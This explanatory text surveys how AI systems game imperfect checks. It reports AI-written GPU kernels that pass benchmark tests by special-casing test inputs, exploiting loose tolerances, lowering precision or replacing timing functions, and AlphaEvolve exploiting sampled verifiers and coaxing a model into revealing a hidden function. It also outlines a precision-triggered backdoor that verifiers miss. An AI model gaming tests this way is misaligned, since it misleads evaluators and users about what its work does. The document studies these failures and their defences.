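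To test this, they hid a backdoor in a digit classifier, controlled by a neuron that adds up chosen numbers. With 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴, the neuron outputs 1 in 64-bit arithmetic and 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. This output switches the rest of the network between working normally and giving wrong answers, so the classifier was right on 98.11% of test images at one precision and 0.11% at the other. The attacker doesn't need to alter the images, because the precision of the machine's arithmetic triggers the backdoor.

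Three further networks behave differently depending on the order in which numbers are added. Szász and colleagues ran them in eight environments, each combining one of two software libraries, a CPU or GPU, and a batch size of one or ten images. They also tested the networks with eight verifiers, one of which they ran in three configurations, and counted a backdoor as missed if the verifier certified any of 100 test images as robust.

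| Network | Environments that triggered the backdoor | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Order1 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

Order3 shows why the verifiers fail. Its neuron adds 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³, which gives 512. If a machine adds 2⁵³ first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. Even a verifier that keeps careful upper and lower bounds gets exactly 512 if it adds in the written order, so its bounds exclude 0. Order1 was easier to catch because the bounds computed in its written order already include the harmful outputs.

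The results for Order3 are also the least worrying in practice, since none of the tested environments added the numbers in a harmful order. Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should still cover every possible order, because it is very hard to know which ones a complex system may use. The precision backdoor is stronger evidence, because all ten configurations missed it and running the network at the other common precision was enough to trigger it. Both this attack and the order attacks require a malicious supplier to design the network, so they provide little evidence about accidental errors in an honestly trained one.

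Szász and colleagues prove that bounds of this kind are sound if the machine always adds in the same order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding. Matching the machine this closely requires detailed knowledge of it. With PyTorch on a GPU, Order1 was wrong on almost every image when it processed them one at a time, but right on 98.11% in batches of ten.

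## Numerical tolerance in tests of AI-written code

Tests of numerical code have to allow for rounding, and language models now write a good deal of that code. For example, they write GPU kernels, which are small programs that each run a calculation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. Neural networks spend most of their running time in these kernels, and few people can write fast ones.

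KernelBench, the standard benchmark for this task, has 250 problems. Each comes with a reference program in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and a language model has to write a faster replacement. KernelBench runs both programs on random inputs and compares their outputs. If they match within a tolerance, the replacement's score is its speedup, the reference's running time divided by the replacement's. The intended constraint is that the replacement computes the same function as the reference, but KernelBench enforces only that their outputs nearly agree on the test inputs.

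The tolerance has to cover the rounding differences that arise in correct code, such as those from adding numbers in a different order. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that summing a million 32-bit numbers gives a rounding error of about 0.0001, and that a chain of such steps can raise it to 0.0006.

### A softmax that sums to 384

KernelBench accepts an output y if it differs from the reference by at most t + t|y|, where t is 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit ones. The first term is an absolute tolerance and the second a relative one. For small outputs the second term is negligible, so if every correct output is smaller than t in magnitude, a kernel can return all zeros and pass.

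Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, checked 60 of the problems and found four with this flaw.

| Problem | Largest correct output | Zeros pass at 0.0001 | Zeros pass at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.000004 | yes | yes |
| Frobenius norm | 0.00004 | yes | yes |
| Minimum | 0.0036 | no | yes |
| L2 norm | 0.0068 | no | yes |

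Softmax turns a row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The rows in this problem have 393,216 entries, so the average share is about 0.0000025, roughly 1/4,000 of the 16-bit tolerance.

Two kernels in their results passed because of this. One split each row into 384 chunks of 1,024 entries and applied softmax to each chunk separately. The outputs in each chunk added up to 1, so the row added up to 384 instead of 1. The outputs were typically 384 times too large, but each was off by only about 0.001. This kernel scored 1.741×, and for two days Agarwal and colleagues thought it was their best result. The stricter 32-bit tolerance would have caught this kernel, but not one that returns zeros.

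The other kernel scored 283×. It wrote 0.3% of its output, and its rows added up to 0.0026, as expected if it computed the correct shares for 1,024 entries of each row and skipped the rest. Agarwal and colleagues investigated it only because the speed was physically impossible. A real softmax has to read and write the whole array, which takes a minimum amount of time. KernelBench's separate cheating check missed both kernels because it flags calls to ready-made library functions, and they made none.

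### Mistakes that a ranking rewards

Agarwal and colleagues call these kernels exploits but report that the kernels arose without optimization pressure. They sampled the kernels from a language model without training it on the scores. The chunked softmax looks like an ordinary programming mistake, since GPU kernels normally process data in blocks of about that size.

The first two of the three conditions for exploitation clearly held, since the test accepted the incorrect kernels and they scored higher than correct ones. The third did not, because no search had steered toward them. The kernels satisfied the constraint only nominally, and the exploitation began when the researchers ranked their results by speed. That ranking would have put a kernel that did almost none of the required computation far ahead of the fastest kernel that passed their later, stricter checks, which scored 3.057×.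 Whether the model made a mistake or found a trick makes no difference to a developer who keeps the fastest of many samples or trains a model on the scores.

Developers do train on such scores. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) gave the model no reward unless every output was within 0.001 of the reference. This tolerance is absolute, so a kernel that returned only zeros would pass on any problem whose correct outputs are all within 0.001 of zero. The reward levels off as speed increases, which limits the gain from a false speedup. A correct kernel that matches the baseline's speed earns about 0.55 and no kernel can earn more than 1, so a false speedup of 283× would not double the reward.

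Tehrani and colleagues list six kinds of cheating they observed, such as calling the library function that the kernel was meant to replace. None relies on the tolerance, but this is only mildly reassuring because their defences mainly check for kernels that never run or do no useful work. A chunked softmax runs and does a lot of work, and it would pass as correct if the tolerance were loose enough.

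### Shortcuts that depend on the test inputs

A GPT-5.5 kernel that scored a 374× speedup is much harder to explain as a mistake. The task was to compute ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. KernelBench draws its test inputs from between 0 and 1, so ReLU doesn't change them. The kernel checked whether the input was 4,096 by 393,216, the exact size used in the test, and if so returned it untouched. It computed ReLU only for other sizes.

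The tolerance played no part here, since the output matched exactly. Zhang and colleagues found this kernel by testing on inputs that the models had not seen. They kept the original inputs and added three variations, multiplying every value by 3, 0.01 or −1. They tried seven leading models in May 2026 and kept each model's fastest correct kernel out of five for each problem. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one model's kernel passed the original test but failed a hidden one, most often the one with negative inputs.

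Some of these failures were honest errors. One GPT-5.5 kernel computed a variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average, which loses accuracy when the two are nearly equal. Its error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs but reached 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large.

Zhang and colleagues asked two language models to read the code of 453 kernels that had passed every test and beaten the reference, to find what the hidden inputs had missed. Both models flagged the same six kernels, and the researchers judged four to be genuine hacks. One kernel was supposed to average a loss over a table of about a billion entries, multiplying each entry by the label of its column, but it used the label of the row instead. With random entries and labels, the two averages typically differ by only about 0.00001, so the kernel passed. A relative tolerance would not have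 caught the error either, because the correct answer is close to 1. Inputs with a pattern, such as a table in which a few columns are much larger than the others, would have exposed it.

Another of the four is a doubtful case. It computes running products along a row and stops once a product reaches zero, leaving the remaining outputs at zero. This is correct for ordinary numbers, since zero times any of them is zero. The output is wrong only if an infinity or a "not a number" code comes later in the row, so whether this is a hack depends on whether the kernel was required to handle such values.

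### Is it cheating to compute in fewer digits?

A kernel can also save time by doing the right calculation less precisely. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits and a 16-bit number only two or three, but a GPU can move twice as many 16-bit numbers through memory in the same time and multiply them faster. A kernel can therefore convert its 32-bit inputs to 16 bits, do the calculation, and convert the result back. The output has the right format and may well be within the test's tolerance.

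Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) found in *SOL-ExecBench* that lowering precision was the most common trick AI agents used on NVIDIA's benchmark of 235 kernel problems. The benchmark's checks rejected 589 of roughly 4,060 submissions (14.5%). Lowered precision accounted for 259 rejections, or 6.4% of all submissions. The next most common trick, with 134 rejections, was replacing the functions that measure running time.

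An agent that replaces the clock is cheating on any reasonable reading of the task, but researchers disagree about whether lowering precision is also cheating. Those who think it is can point out that the problem specifies 32-bit numbers. The user may need the extra digits later, for instance to subtract two nearly equal results, and a kernel that drops them has solved an easier problem. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) proposes written specifications for kernels that state, among other things, which inputs are covered, what counts as the correct result, how far a kernel may deviate from that result and how to measure the deviation. One of Veit's model contracts forbids a kernel from keeping its running totals at a lower precision than it declares, so a kernel that declares 16-bit totals would not break that contract.

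However, the tolerance is often the only stated accuracy requirement, and a kernel that meets it has done what was required. Engineers routinely trade precision for speed, and PyTorch has a one-line setting for TF32, a mode that rounds 32-bit numbers to about three digits before multiplying them. Zhang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as negligible for running neural networks, and they turned TF32 on for the reference programs, so a kernel that uses it no longer has an advantage over the reference. This change and the hidden inputs together reduced GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.43× to 0.88×. On problems dominated by matrix multiplication, the change to the reference explains most of the drop.

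Lin and colleagues take a middle position. They permit lower precision if the inputs and outputs keep the same data type and the result meets a tight tolerance, because some problems do not need all 32 bits.

If lowering precision is cheating, the author of the reference program sets the specification by declaring a number format, and the tolerance only helps detect departures from it. Comparing outputs can't fully enforce such a rule, so the code also needs to be inspected. SOL-ExecBench uses a language model to do this.

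Meeting a test's tolerance is a good defence of lower precision only if someone chose the tolerance with the user's needs in mind. KernelBench's tolerance of 0.01, for example, depends only on the number format, not on the problem. If the tolerance alone defined correctness, whoever picked it would set the specification, and a softmax kernel that returned only zeros would be correct even though nobody could use it.

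Choosing the tolerance that way is difficult. Lin and colleagues run the reference repeatedly on random inputs, find the absolute tolerance that these runs require, and multiply it by 1.25. Veit considers it circular to copy a tolerance from one implementation's measured error, because any less accurate kernel then fails, even if the difference is harmless. Veit would instead derive the tolerance from the number format, how much the calculation amplifies errors, and the accuracy that later steps need. This also takes judgement. In Veit's main example, the inputs are 8-bit numbers with rounding errors of up to 6%, and the contract allows a 0.5% error in the result, which includes some deliberate slack. For another contract, on mixed-precision training, Veit gives only a placeholder.

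Benchmark designers can avoid much of the dispute by stating in the task whether lower precision is allowed. They can also let the reference use the same lower precision, as Zhang and colleagues did, which removes the reward for lowering precision, so they don't need to detect it.

### Relative error and row sums

The most direct fix for the softmax flaw is to measure error relative to the size of the correct output. Agarwal and colleagues treat the whole output as one vector and require the length of the error vector to be less than 2% of the length of the correct vector. A kernel that returns zeros then has an error of 100%, whatever the scale of the problem. The second kernel, which left nearly everything unwritten, has an error of almost 100%, and the chunked softmax has an error of about 38,000%.

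They divide by the length of the whole vector because dividing each output's error by its correct value fails when that value is at or near zero. An early version of their measure made three correct convolution kernels look wrong by a factor of 10¹¹. But dividing by the whole vector's length can miss errors in small outputs when other outputs are large. They also limit the largest single error to 5% of the largest correct output, but a kernel can still get a few outputs completely wrong if their correct values are below that limit.

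In three KernelBench problems, the correct output is always zero. One of them first caps every value at 0 and then raises every negative value to 0. GPT-5.5 wrote code that skipped the computation and returned zeros, for speedups of 34× to 235×. Because these outputs were correct, no tolerance could exclude them, so Zhang and colleagues dropped the problems.

Tests can also check invariants, which are properties that every correct output must have. Each row of a softmax must add up to 1, and neither of the two wrong kernels met this condition. Agarwal and colleagues write that a kernel cannot satisfy such conditions by accident. But a kernel designed to pass could ignore its input, write 1/393,216 everywhere and have perfect row sums. Its relative error on KernelBench's inputs would be about 28%, so checking both row sums and relative error works better than checking either alone.

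A third check compares how much of the output the kernel wrote with how much of the reference's output is nonzero. This check would miss the chunked softmax, because that kernel's rows could add up to 384 only if it had written all 384 chunks. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless say that any one of their three checks detects both wrong kernels.

Simply tightening the tolerance has bigger drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues rescored all seven models' kernels with a tolerance of 0.0001 instead of 0.001. On single-operation problems, the share solved fell from 99% to 83% for GPT-5.5 and from 95% to 71% for Claude Opus 4.7, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 83%. The researchers attribute the losses to legitimate rounding in long sums. The stricter test also made GPT-5.5 look faster, raising its average speedup from 0.90× to 1.25×, because its kernels were slow on most of the problems it no longer solved.

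### Varied inputs and deliberately wrong kernels

*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports that tests combining varied inputs, a 64-bit reference and a separate tolerance for each operation and number format caught all 9 kernels with planted errors and passed all 15 correct ones. The sample is small, and several of the planted errors were large, such as a missing square root or a missing factor of one half.

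Changing what a test examines may matter more than changing its threshold. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) rechecked a collection of accepted kernels and found that 39.5% failed tests that involve no tolerance. These tests check whether repeated runs agree, whether a kernel works for other array sizes, and whether it carries infinities and "not a number" values through to its output. Adding tests that use a tolerance raised the failure rate to 62.1%.

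Some of these failures are arguably not faults. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the array sizes fixed, because fast kernels often get their speed from being written for one size. In one of their examples, a loop over exactly 64 channels let the compiler keep all the intermediate values in the processor's fastest storage, and the kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. So a test with new sizes is fair only if the task says the kernel must handle them.

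Veit's proposal includes a way to check the tests themselves. Each contract needs a correct kernel that passes and a plausible wrong one that passes basic checks but fails the full measurement. For a rule about 32-bit totals, the wrong kernel might switch to 16 bits for large blocks. Inputs whose total is too large for the 16-bit format would expose it. These inputs could miss a kernel that uses TF32 or the 16-bit format bfloat16, because both cover the same range as 32-bit numbers and lose only digits.

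Testing a kernel that returns zeros would have immediately revealed KernelBench's flaw. The mistake is easy to repeat. In one of 12 problems that Agarwal and colleagues wrote themselves, the largest correct output was 0.0125, barely above the 16-bit tolerance. After they rescaled the inputs, the largest output in every problem was at least 38.9 times the tolerance.

### Letting one model attack and another repair

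Researchers can also automate the search for wrong kernels that pass tests. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) used one language model, the hacker, to try to pass a test without doing the task. A second, the fixer, then changed the test to block the trick. The system accepted the change only if a legitimate solution still passed, and the hacker then looked for another trick. The hacker could read the test's code, and the fixers working on different problems shared their repairs.

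They ran this loop on KernelBench's single-operation problems with Gemini 3 Flash in both roles. They then had two stronger models attack the repaired test on a matrix multiplication problem, without showing them the test's code. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro one of 15 publicly known tricks as a hint in some of its attacks. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of honest solutions that passed.

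| Test | Gemini attacks, with hints | Gemini attacks, no hints | Opus 4.7 attacks, no hints | Honest Gemini | Honest Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 61% | 98% | 90% |
| Repaired by the loop | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Repaired, then relaxed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% | 92% |

The loop's final test blocked every attack but also every legitimate solution. To save effort, Zhong and colleagues had checked the repairs only against KernelBench's reference program, which never uses PyTorch's standard method for loading custom GPU code, so nobody noticed when the fixers blocked that method. They then showed the fixer some legitimate solutions that had failed, and it relaxed two of its checks. Legitimate solutions passed again, and the attacks still failed.

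These results are weak evidence about tolerances. An attack counted as a success only if its reported speedup was at least 12×. Zhong and colleagues chose this threshold over 10× to exclude a few TF32 kernels, which they regard as "arguably legitimate". It would also exclude the chunked softmax, whose speedup was 1.741×. The outputs of the matrix multiplication are large sums, so an output of zeros would have failed even the original test. The repairs that Zhong and colleagues list address matters such as timing, random seeds and keeping the kernel's process separate from the reference's, not the size of the permitted error.

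The loop was less effective on Terminal Bench, a set of varied command-line tasks. For these tasks, a language model supplied the honest solutions during the repairs. Over 77 tasks, the success rate fell from 39% to 17% for attacks without hints and from 50% to 39% for attacks with hints. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. In one task, which was to debug a logistic regression, the fixer added a check that compared gradients with a reference. This stopped attackers from faking the result but also rejected honest solutions that had changed the formula being optimized, for example by adding a term to prevent overfitting.

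## Constraints checked only at sampled points or time steps

Suppose a function f(x) must never be negative between x = 0 and x = 1, and a program checks it only at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to x = 1. The function cos(20πx) passes because it equals 1 at every checked point, but it equals −1 halfway between them and is negative over half of the range. Requiring f(x) to be at least 0.9 at the same eleven points would not catch the violation.

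To rule out such dips, the designer needs a limit on how fast f can change. If the checked points are a distance h apart, every x is within h/2 of one of them. If f also changes by at most L per unit of x, then f(x) is at most Lh/2 below the value at that point. So f cannot be negative anywhere if it is at least Lh/2 at every checked point. For cos(20πx), L is 20π, or about 63, so with h = 0.1 the constraint must require a value of at least 3.14 at each checked point. The cosine equals 1 at those points, so it does not meet this requirement.

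This repair also rejects some valid functions. The function 2 + cos(20πx) never falls below 1, but it fails because its value at the checked points is 3, less than the required 3.14. With a spacing of 0.01, the required value drops to 0.31 and the function passes. A function that touches zero somewhere fails at practically any spacing, and the best solution often touches zero because the constraint is active there. The margin then lowers the best achievable score by roughly the shadow price times Lh/2. A finer grid reduces this loss but takes more checks. At a spacing of 0.01, a line needs 101 checks, a square about 10,000, and the six joint angles of a robot arm about a trillion.

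Twenty random points would all miss the cosine's negative half only about once in a million tries, but random points are much worse at finding narrow dips. If f is negative on a thousandth of the range, 100 random points miss the dip nine times out of ten, and an optimizer keeps the candidates whose dips the points missed.

Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment that shows both weaknesses. The computer scientist Charles Ofria bred digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, the system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The organisms got faster anyway. The test used the same inputs every time, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. Ofria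 then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in normal runs. Certain tasks sped up copying, and organisms evolved that performed those tasks only some of the time. A mutant that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent during the run itself, instead of relying on a separate test, and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

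### AlphaEvolve between the checked points

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner report a "cheating phenomenon" in their tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. One cause they name is a verifier that replaces a global condition, such as positivity, with a discrete version of it, as in the cosine example. AlphaEvolve still made small improvements on the best known solution for 23 of the problems and matched it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

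The first problem they attempted, finding a function f that overlaps well with shifted copies of itself, went wrong in this way. For each shift between 0 and 1, the scoring program integrated the product of f and its shifted copy. The score was the smallest of these integrals divided by the square of f's total size. Earlier mathematicians had proved that no function can score above 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the numerical integration to get an impossibly high score.

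Numerical integration estimates an area from values at sampled points. It gives an area of 1 for cos(20πx) with the eleven points above, but the true area is 0. Georgiev and colleagues write that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions with a fixed step width, which had worked well on related problems. A finite sum gives the integrals of such functions exactly, which leaves no sampling error to exploit.

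The failure was subtler in a problem about networks, because every point AlphaEvolve supplied was valid. A network with many links must contain some triangles, meaning three nodes all linked to each other. The task was to find the smallest possible share of triangles for every share of links. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 networks, each giving one point on a graph of triangles against links. The scoring program joined the points with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath.

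The true curve consists of arcs that bulge upward, so a straight line between two points on the same arc runs below the curve. For example, a network with half of all possible links can have no triangles, while one with two-thirds of them must contain at least 22.2% of all possible triangles. Halfway between these two link densities, the straight line gives 11.1%, but the true minimum is 11.9%. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible, and its area was smaller than the true minimum.

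The researchers fixed the scoring by using a limit on how fast the curve can rise. The minimum share of triangles never falls as links are added, and it rises by at most three times the added share of links. The new program therefore draws a flat line to the left of each point and a line with a slope of 3 to the right, then measures the area below all these lines. The true curve is never above these lines, so AlphaEvolve could no longer score better than the true curve, and its points converged to the correct curve. With points 0.01 apart, this method overstates the curve by at most 0.03.

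The same problem arises when programs are scored on only some of their possible inputs. In a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the task was to find the fewest rectangular tiles that cover an n × n grid except for one square in each row and column. The prompt specified a method that works for every n, but the evaluator scored programs only on values of n that are perfect squares, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found programs that are optimal for all perfect squares. Georgiev and colleagues plot one of these programs at other sizes, where it performs erratically, and attribute this to the scoring.

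The researchers took more care with a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that fits through a corridor with two turns. AlphaEvolve proposed a path, and a program started with a sofa that filled the corridor and cut away every part that left the corridor on that path. If the program checked only a few positions, it could miss parts that left the corridor and returned between two of them, which would make the sofa too large. The researchers smoothed the path, made every movement very small, and counted only cells of the sofa that provably stayed inside for the whole journey. This gave a guaranteed volume of 1.81, and they estimate the actual volume at 1.84. They put the larger of two earlier candidates at about 1.77, which is below even the guaranteed volume of the new sofa.

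In a problem about touching cylinders, AlphaEvolve could have exploited numerical inaccuracies by making the cylinders nearly parallel, so the program required them to touch inside a box of limited size. For a problem about where a function last changes sign, the team compared a fast "leaky" verifier with a slower one that used exact fractions. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a similar exact check on a finished result. The circle packings needed no sampling, because a program can check all 429 of their constraints.

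One of the loopholes was non-numerical and arose in a guessing game. AlphaEvolve's programs could pay to ask a cheap language model simple questions about a hidden function, which the model had instructions never to reveal. Over time, the programs came to phrase their questions so that the model sometimes named the function.

### Solar panels that cast no shadow

A flat solar panel catches little light when the sun is low. Panels arranged in a three-dimensional structure can collect more from the same area of roof, because some of them face the sun at any time of day. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite programs that generate such structures. A simulator scored each structure by the electricity it would produce in Boston on 21 June.

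The simulator samples both space and time. It divides each panel into small cells and traces a line from the centre of each cell toward the sun once for every six minutes of daylight. If the line hits another panel, the cell counts as shaded.

The first search found designs that produced about four times as much electricity as a flat panel. They contained unsupported panels that hung in mid-air, so that light could pass underneath. No condition required panels to have support, so finer sampling would not have prevented this. Antigravity, Google's coding agent, identified the flaw and proposed a new check. The check starts from the panels that touch the ground and repeatedly adds panels that share a corner with those already reached. A design with any unreached panels receives a large penalty. This check is still looser than the intended constraint, because a panel attached at a single corner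 passes even if it would really fall off.

The next search produced slivers less than a millimetre across and stacks of overlapping panels. The gaps between stacked panels were so small that the simulator did not detect the panels shading one another, so several could collect the same light. This was probably because ray-tracing programs commonly ignore anything very close to the start of a ray, to prevent rounding errors from making a surface shade itself. A check on total energy could catch such designs without finer sampling, because no structure can absorb more direct sunlight than falls on its outline.

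Brenner and colleagues made these repairs repeatedly. After each search, they had Antigravity and a human expert inspect the best designs, then patched the simulator or the scoring and searched again. Their patches included a strict boundary and penalties for overlapping panels. They added the boundary because some designs had also escaped shadows by placing panels outside the permitted space. The table shows the surviving designs, along with a flat panel and an open cube that other researchers designed in 2012.

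| Design | Panel area allowed, relative to the base | Daily energy (mWh) | Relative to flat panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1× | 1,012 | 1.00 |
| Tilted sawtooth | 3× | 1,838 | 1.82 |
| High table | 3× | 2,012 | 1.99 |
| Open cube (2012) | 5× | 2,265 | 2.24 |
| Cavity with a central divider | 5× | 2,331 | 2.30 |
| Tilted waffle | 20× | 2,314 | 2.29 |

The paper describes structures up to 20 metres wide, but these energies fit a model only a few centimetres wide, so the last column is more useful.

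The high table, an east wall and a west wall joined by a flat roof, is the most convincing result. It produces 89% of the open cube's energy with 40% less panel area. The cavity design beats the open cube by only 2.9%, and remaining errors in the simulator could explain a margin that small. Brenner and colleagues do not report rescoring the cavity design with smaller cells or shorter time steps. They found the earlier exploits because the designs looked absurd, so they could have missed a 3% exploit in a design that looked sensible.

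The waffle's score is also odd because it is lower than the cavity's. A limit of 20 times the base area permits every design that a limit of 5 times permits, so the best design under the looser limit must score at least as high as the cavity. The waffle's lower score mainly shows that this search did not find the best design, although Brenner and colleagues take it as a sign of a physical ceiling caused by self-shading.

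Patching and rerunning does not always produce a usable result. Lehman and colleagues describe how the computer scientist William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between the atoms. The search placed all the atoms at the same point, where the model gave a very low energy. The physicists patched the model, but the next search produced a result that violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

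### Creatures that gain energy from the time step

Karl Sims had already run into these problems in the 1990s, when he evolved virtual swimmers made of connected blocks. As Lehman and colleagues recount, his simulator at first used Euler's method, which treats speed and acceleration as constant during each time step. This worked well for ordinary motion, but errors accumulated when parts moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the errors propelled them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

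Euler's method adds energy at every time step when it simulates a limb swinging on a spring. If x is the limb's position, v its speed and ω the rate of swinging in radians per second, the acceleration is −ω²x. With a time step h, the method replaces x with x + hv and v with v − hω²x. The limb's energy is proportional to ω²x² + v², and substituting the new values shows that each step multiplies it by 1 + ω²h², whereas a real spring without friction would keep its energy constant.

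With time steps of 0.01 seconds, a limb that swings once per second gains 48% in energy over a second. At five swings per second, its energy grows about 12,000-fold. Drag from the water would absorb some of this, but fast twitching would still gain far more energy than slow strokes. Halving the time step cuts the gain per step to a quarter but doubles the number of steps, so the growth rate falls by about half.

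Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it estimated to be more stable, to save computing time. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. With long steps, their lowest cells could sink into the floor before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed those cells out with an upward force. This gave the robots energy they had not generated themselves, and they vibrated their way across the floor.

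The floor in such a simulator works like a soft penalty, since a body can enter it but gets pushed back. If the push grows in proportion to depth, as with a spring, a robot that sinks ten times as deep comes out with a hundred times the energy. Here the robot's body determined how often the simulator checked for a collision, whereas a fixed time step would have limited how deep the robot could sink at a given speed. The researchers raised the minimum body size, changed the time-step formula and added more damping on contact with the ground.

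Robert Feldt's 1997 aircraft brake looks similar but resulted from a simple bug. Feldt evolved software to control the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. A good solution had to stop the plane without putting too much force on it, the hook, the cable or the pilot. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers, which made Feldt suspicious. The solutions applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the value rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress.

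Feldt's force calculation was itself wrong, so shorter time steps would not have helped. The fix is to store larger numbers or reject out-of-range values. Sims's jumping creatures also exploited a bug, an error in the collision code that threw them into the air when they knocked the corners of two body parts together in a certain way. In the video game NERO, evolved robots wiggled up vertical walls because of a little-known bug in the game engine.

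### Robots that pass through walls

Path planning for robots has the same weakness as the soft robots' floor. A round robot 40 cm wide, for example, touches a wall 10 cm thick whenever its centre is within 25 cm of the wall's midline, so a path straight through the wall is in collision for 50 cm. If the robot moves at 2 metres per second and the planner checks its position every 0.3 seconds, the checked positions are 60 cm apart. The planner can then miss the collision, because the robot can be just in front of the wall at one check and just behind it at the next.

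If the timing were random, a path straight through the wall would go undetected one time in six. But an optimizer minimizing path length can adjust the timing so that the path goes undetected every time. In *A Differentiable Signed Distance Representation for Continuous Collision Avoidance* (2023), a planner that checked for collisions only at discrete time steps sent a vehicle through a thin wall because that path took less control effort. According to the paper, this can happen even if the optimizer starts from a path that goes around the obstacle.

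A thicker obstacle stops the vehicle from jumping across, but the vehicle can still cut the corner. When the researchers replaced the thin wall with a wide one, the planner steered around it, but the line between two checked positions outside the obstacle passed through its corner. At a right-angled corner, that line can pass inside the tip by up to half the distance between the checked positions.

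The simplest remedy is to check more often. *A Method for Multi-Robot Asynchronous Trajectory Execution in MoveIt2* (2023) describes software that lets several robot arms move at once. Its first version checked two arms for collisions only at the times listed in one arm's planned motion, and missed collisions as a result. The developers then added an adjustable time step, which lets users trade speed for safety, but they acknowledge that the software can still miss collisions between steps. *Design and Development of Autonomous Delivery Robot* (2021) warns that checks at a fixed spacing may miss a collision, but uses them to limit computation.

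A planner can do better by using the robot's clearance, its distance from the nearest obstacle. Suppose the clearance is a at one checked position and b at the next. To hit an obstacle in between, some part of the robot would have to move at least a to reach it and at least b to get from there to the second position. If no part moves as far as a + b, the robot cannot have hit anything. *ART-TEB* (2025) uses this rule for mobile robots. If a robot's centre moves a distance Δd while the robot turns by an angle Δθ, no part of a robot with radius R moves farther than Δd + RΔθ. When the two clearances are equal, each must exceed half of the movement, which is the Lh/2 bound again.

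In the wall example, the clearances are 5 cm on each side and the robot moves 60 cm, so the rule rejects the path. It would also reject a safe path along the middle of a corridor with 20 cm free on either side, because 60 is more than 20 + 20. With one extra check halfway, the robot moves 30 cm between checks and the rule accepts the corridor path. The planner therefore needs extra checks only where the robot is moving fast or close to something.

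Another method is to compute the region that the robot sweeps through between two time steps and keep that region clear of obstacles. Exact swept regions are complicated, so planners use a simpler shape that contains them. The planner in *A Differentiable Signed Distance Representation for Continuous Collision Avoidance* went around the thin wall and stopped cutting the corner when it used this method. The simpler shape was only slightly larger than the true swept region, so the vehicle did not need a long detour.

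*Continuous Collision Detection for a Robotic Arm* (2019) compares continuous and sampled checking on 1,000 random straight paths for an arm on a cable-suspended platform. The continuous method is guaranteed to find every collision, including those sampling misses, but it can also report collisions that would not occur. Testing on random paths probably makes sampled checking look safer than it is in a planner, where an optimizer will use any gap between checks that shortens the route.

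## Safety limits that hold only on average

Even when the program checks every case instead of a sample, a limit on an average can let individual cases exceed it, because cases far below the limit offset those above it. This happened with the van that was overweight on four days out of five. Researchers who train language models often limit harmful answers only on average.

### From every answer to the average answer

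*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual training with a reward model. Annotators ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labeled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model C on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model classifies an answer as harmful if its cost is positive.

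If x is a user's prompt and y the language model's answer, their original problem was:

maximize the average of R(x, y), subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every answer

They found no straightforward way to guarantee this with reinforcement learning, so they solved a different problem:

maximize the average of R(x, y), subject to (average of C(x, y)) + d ≤ 0

Here d is a number the developer raises to make harmful answers rarer. The Lagrangian method then adjusts the penalty for harm during training. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives much the same reason for the switch: the original limit covers every possible response, which makes the problem hard to solve with neural networks. An ordinary language model could not meet that limit exactly, because it gives every string of words at least a tiny probability.

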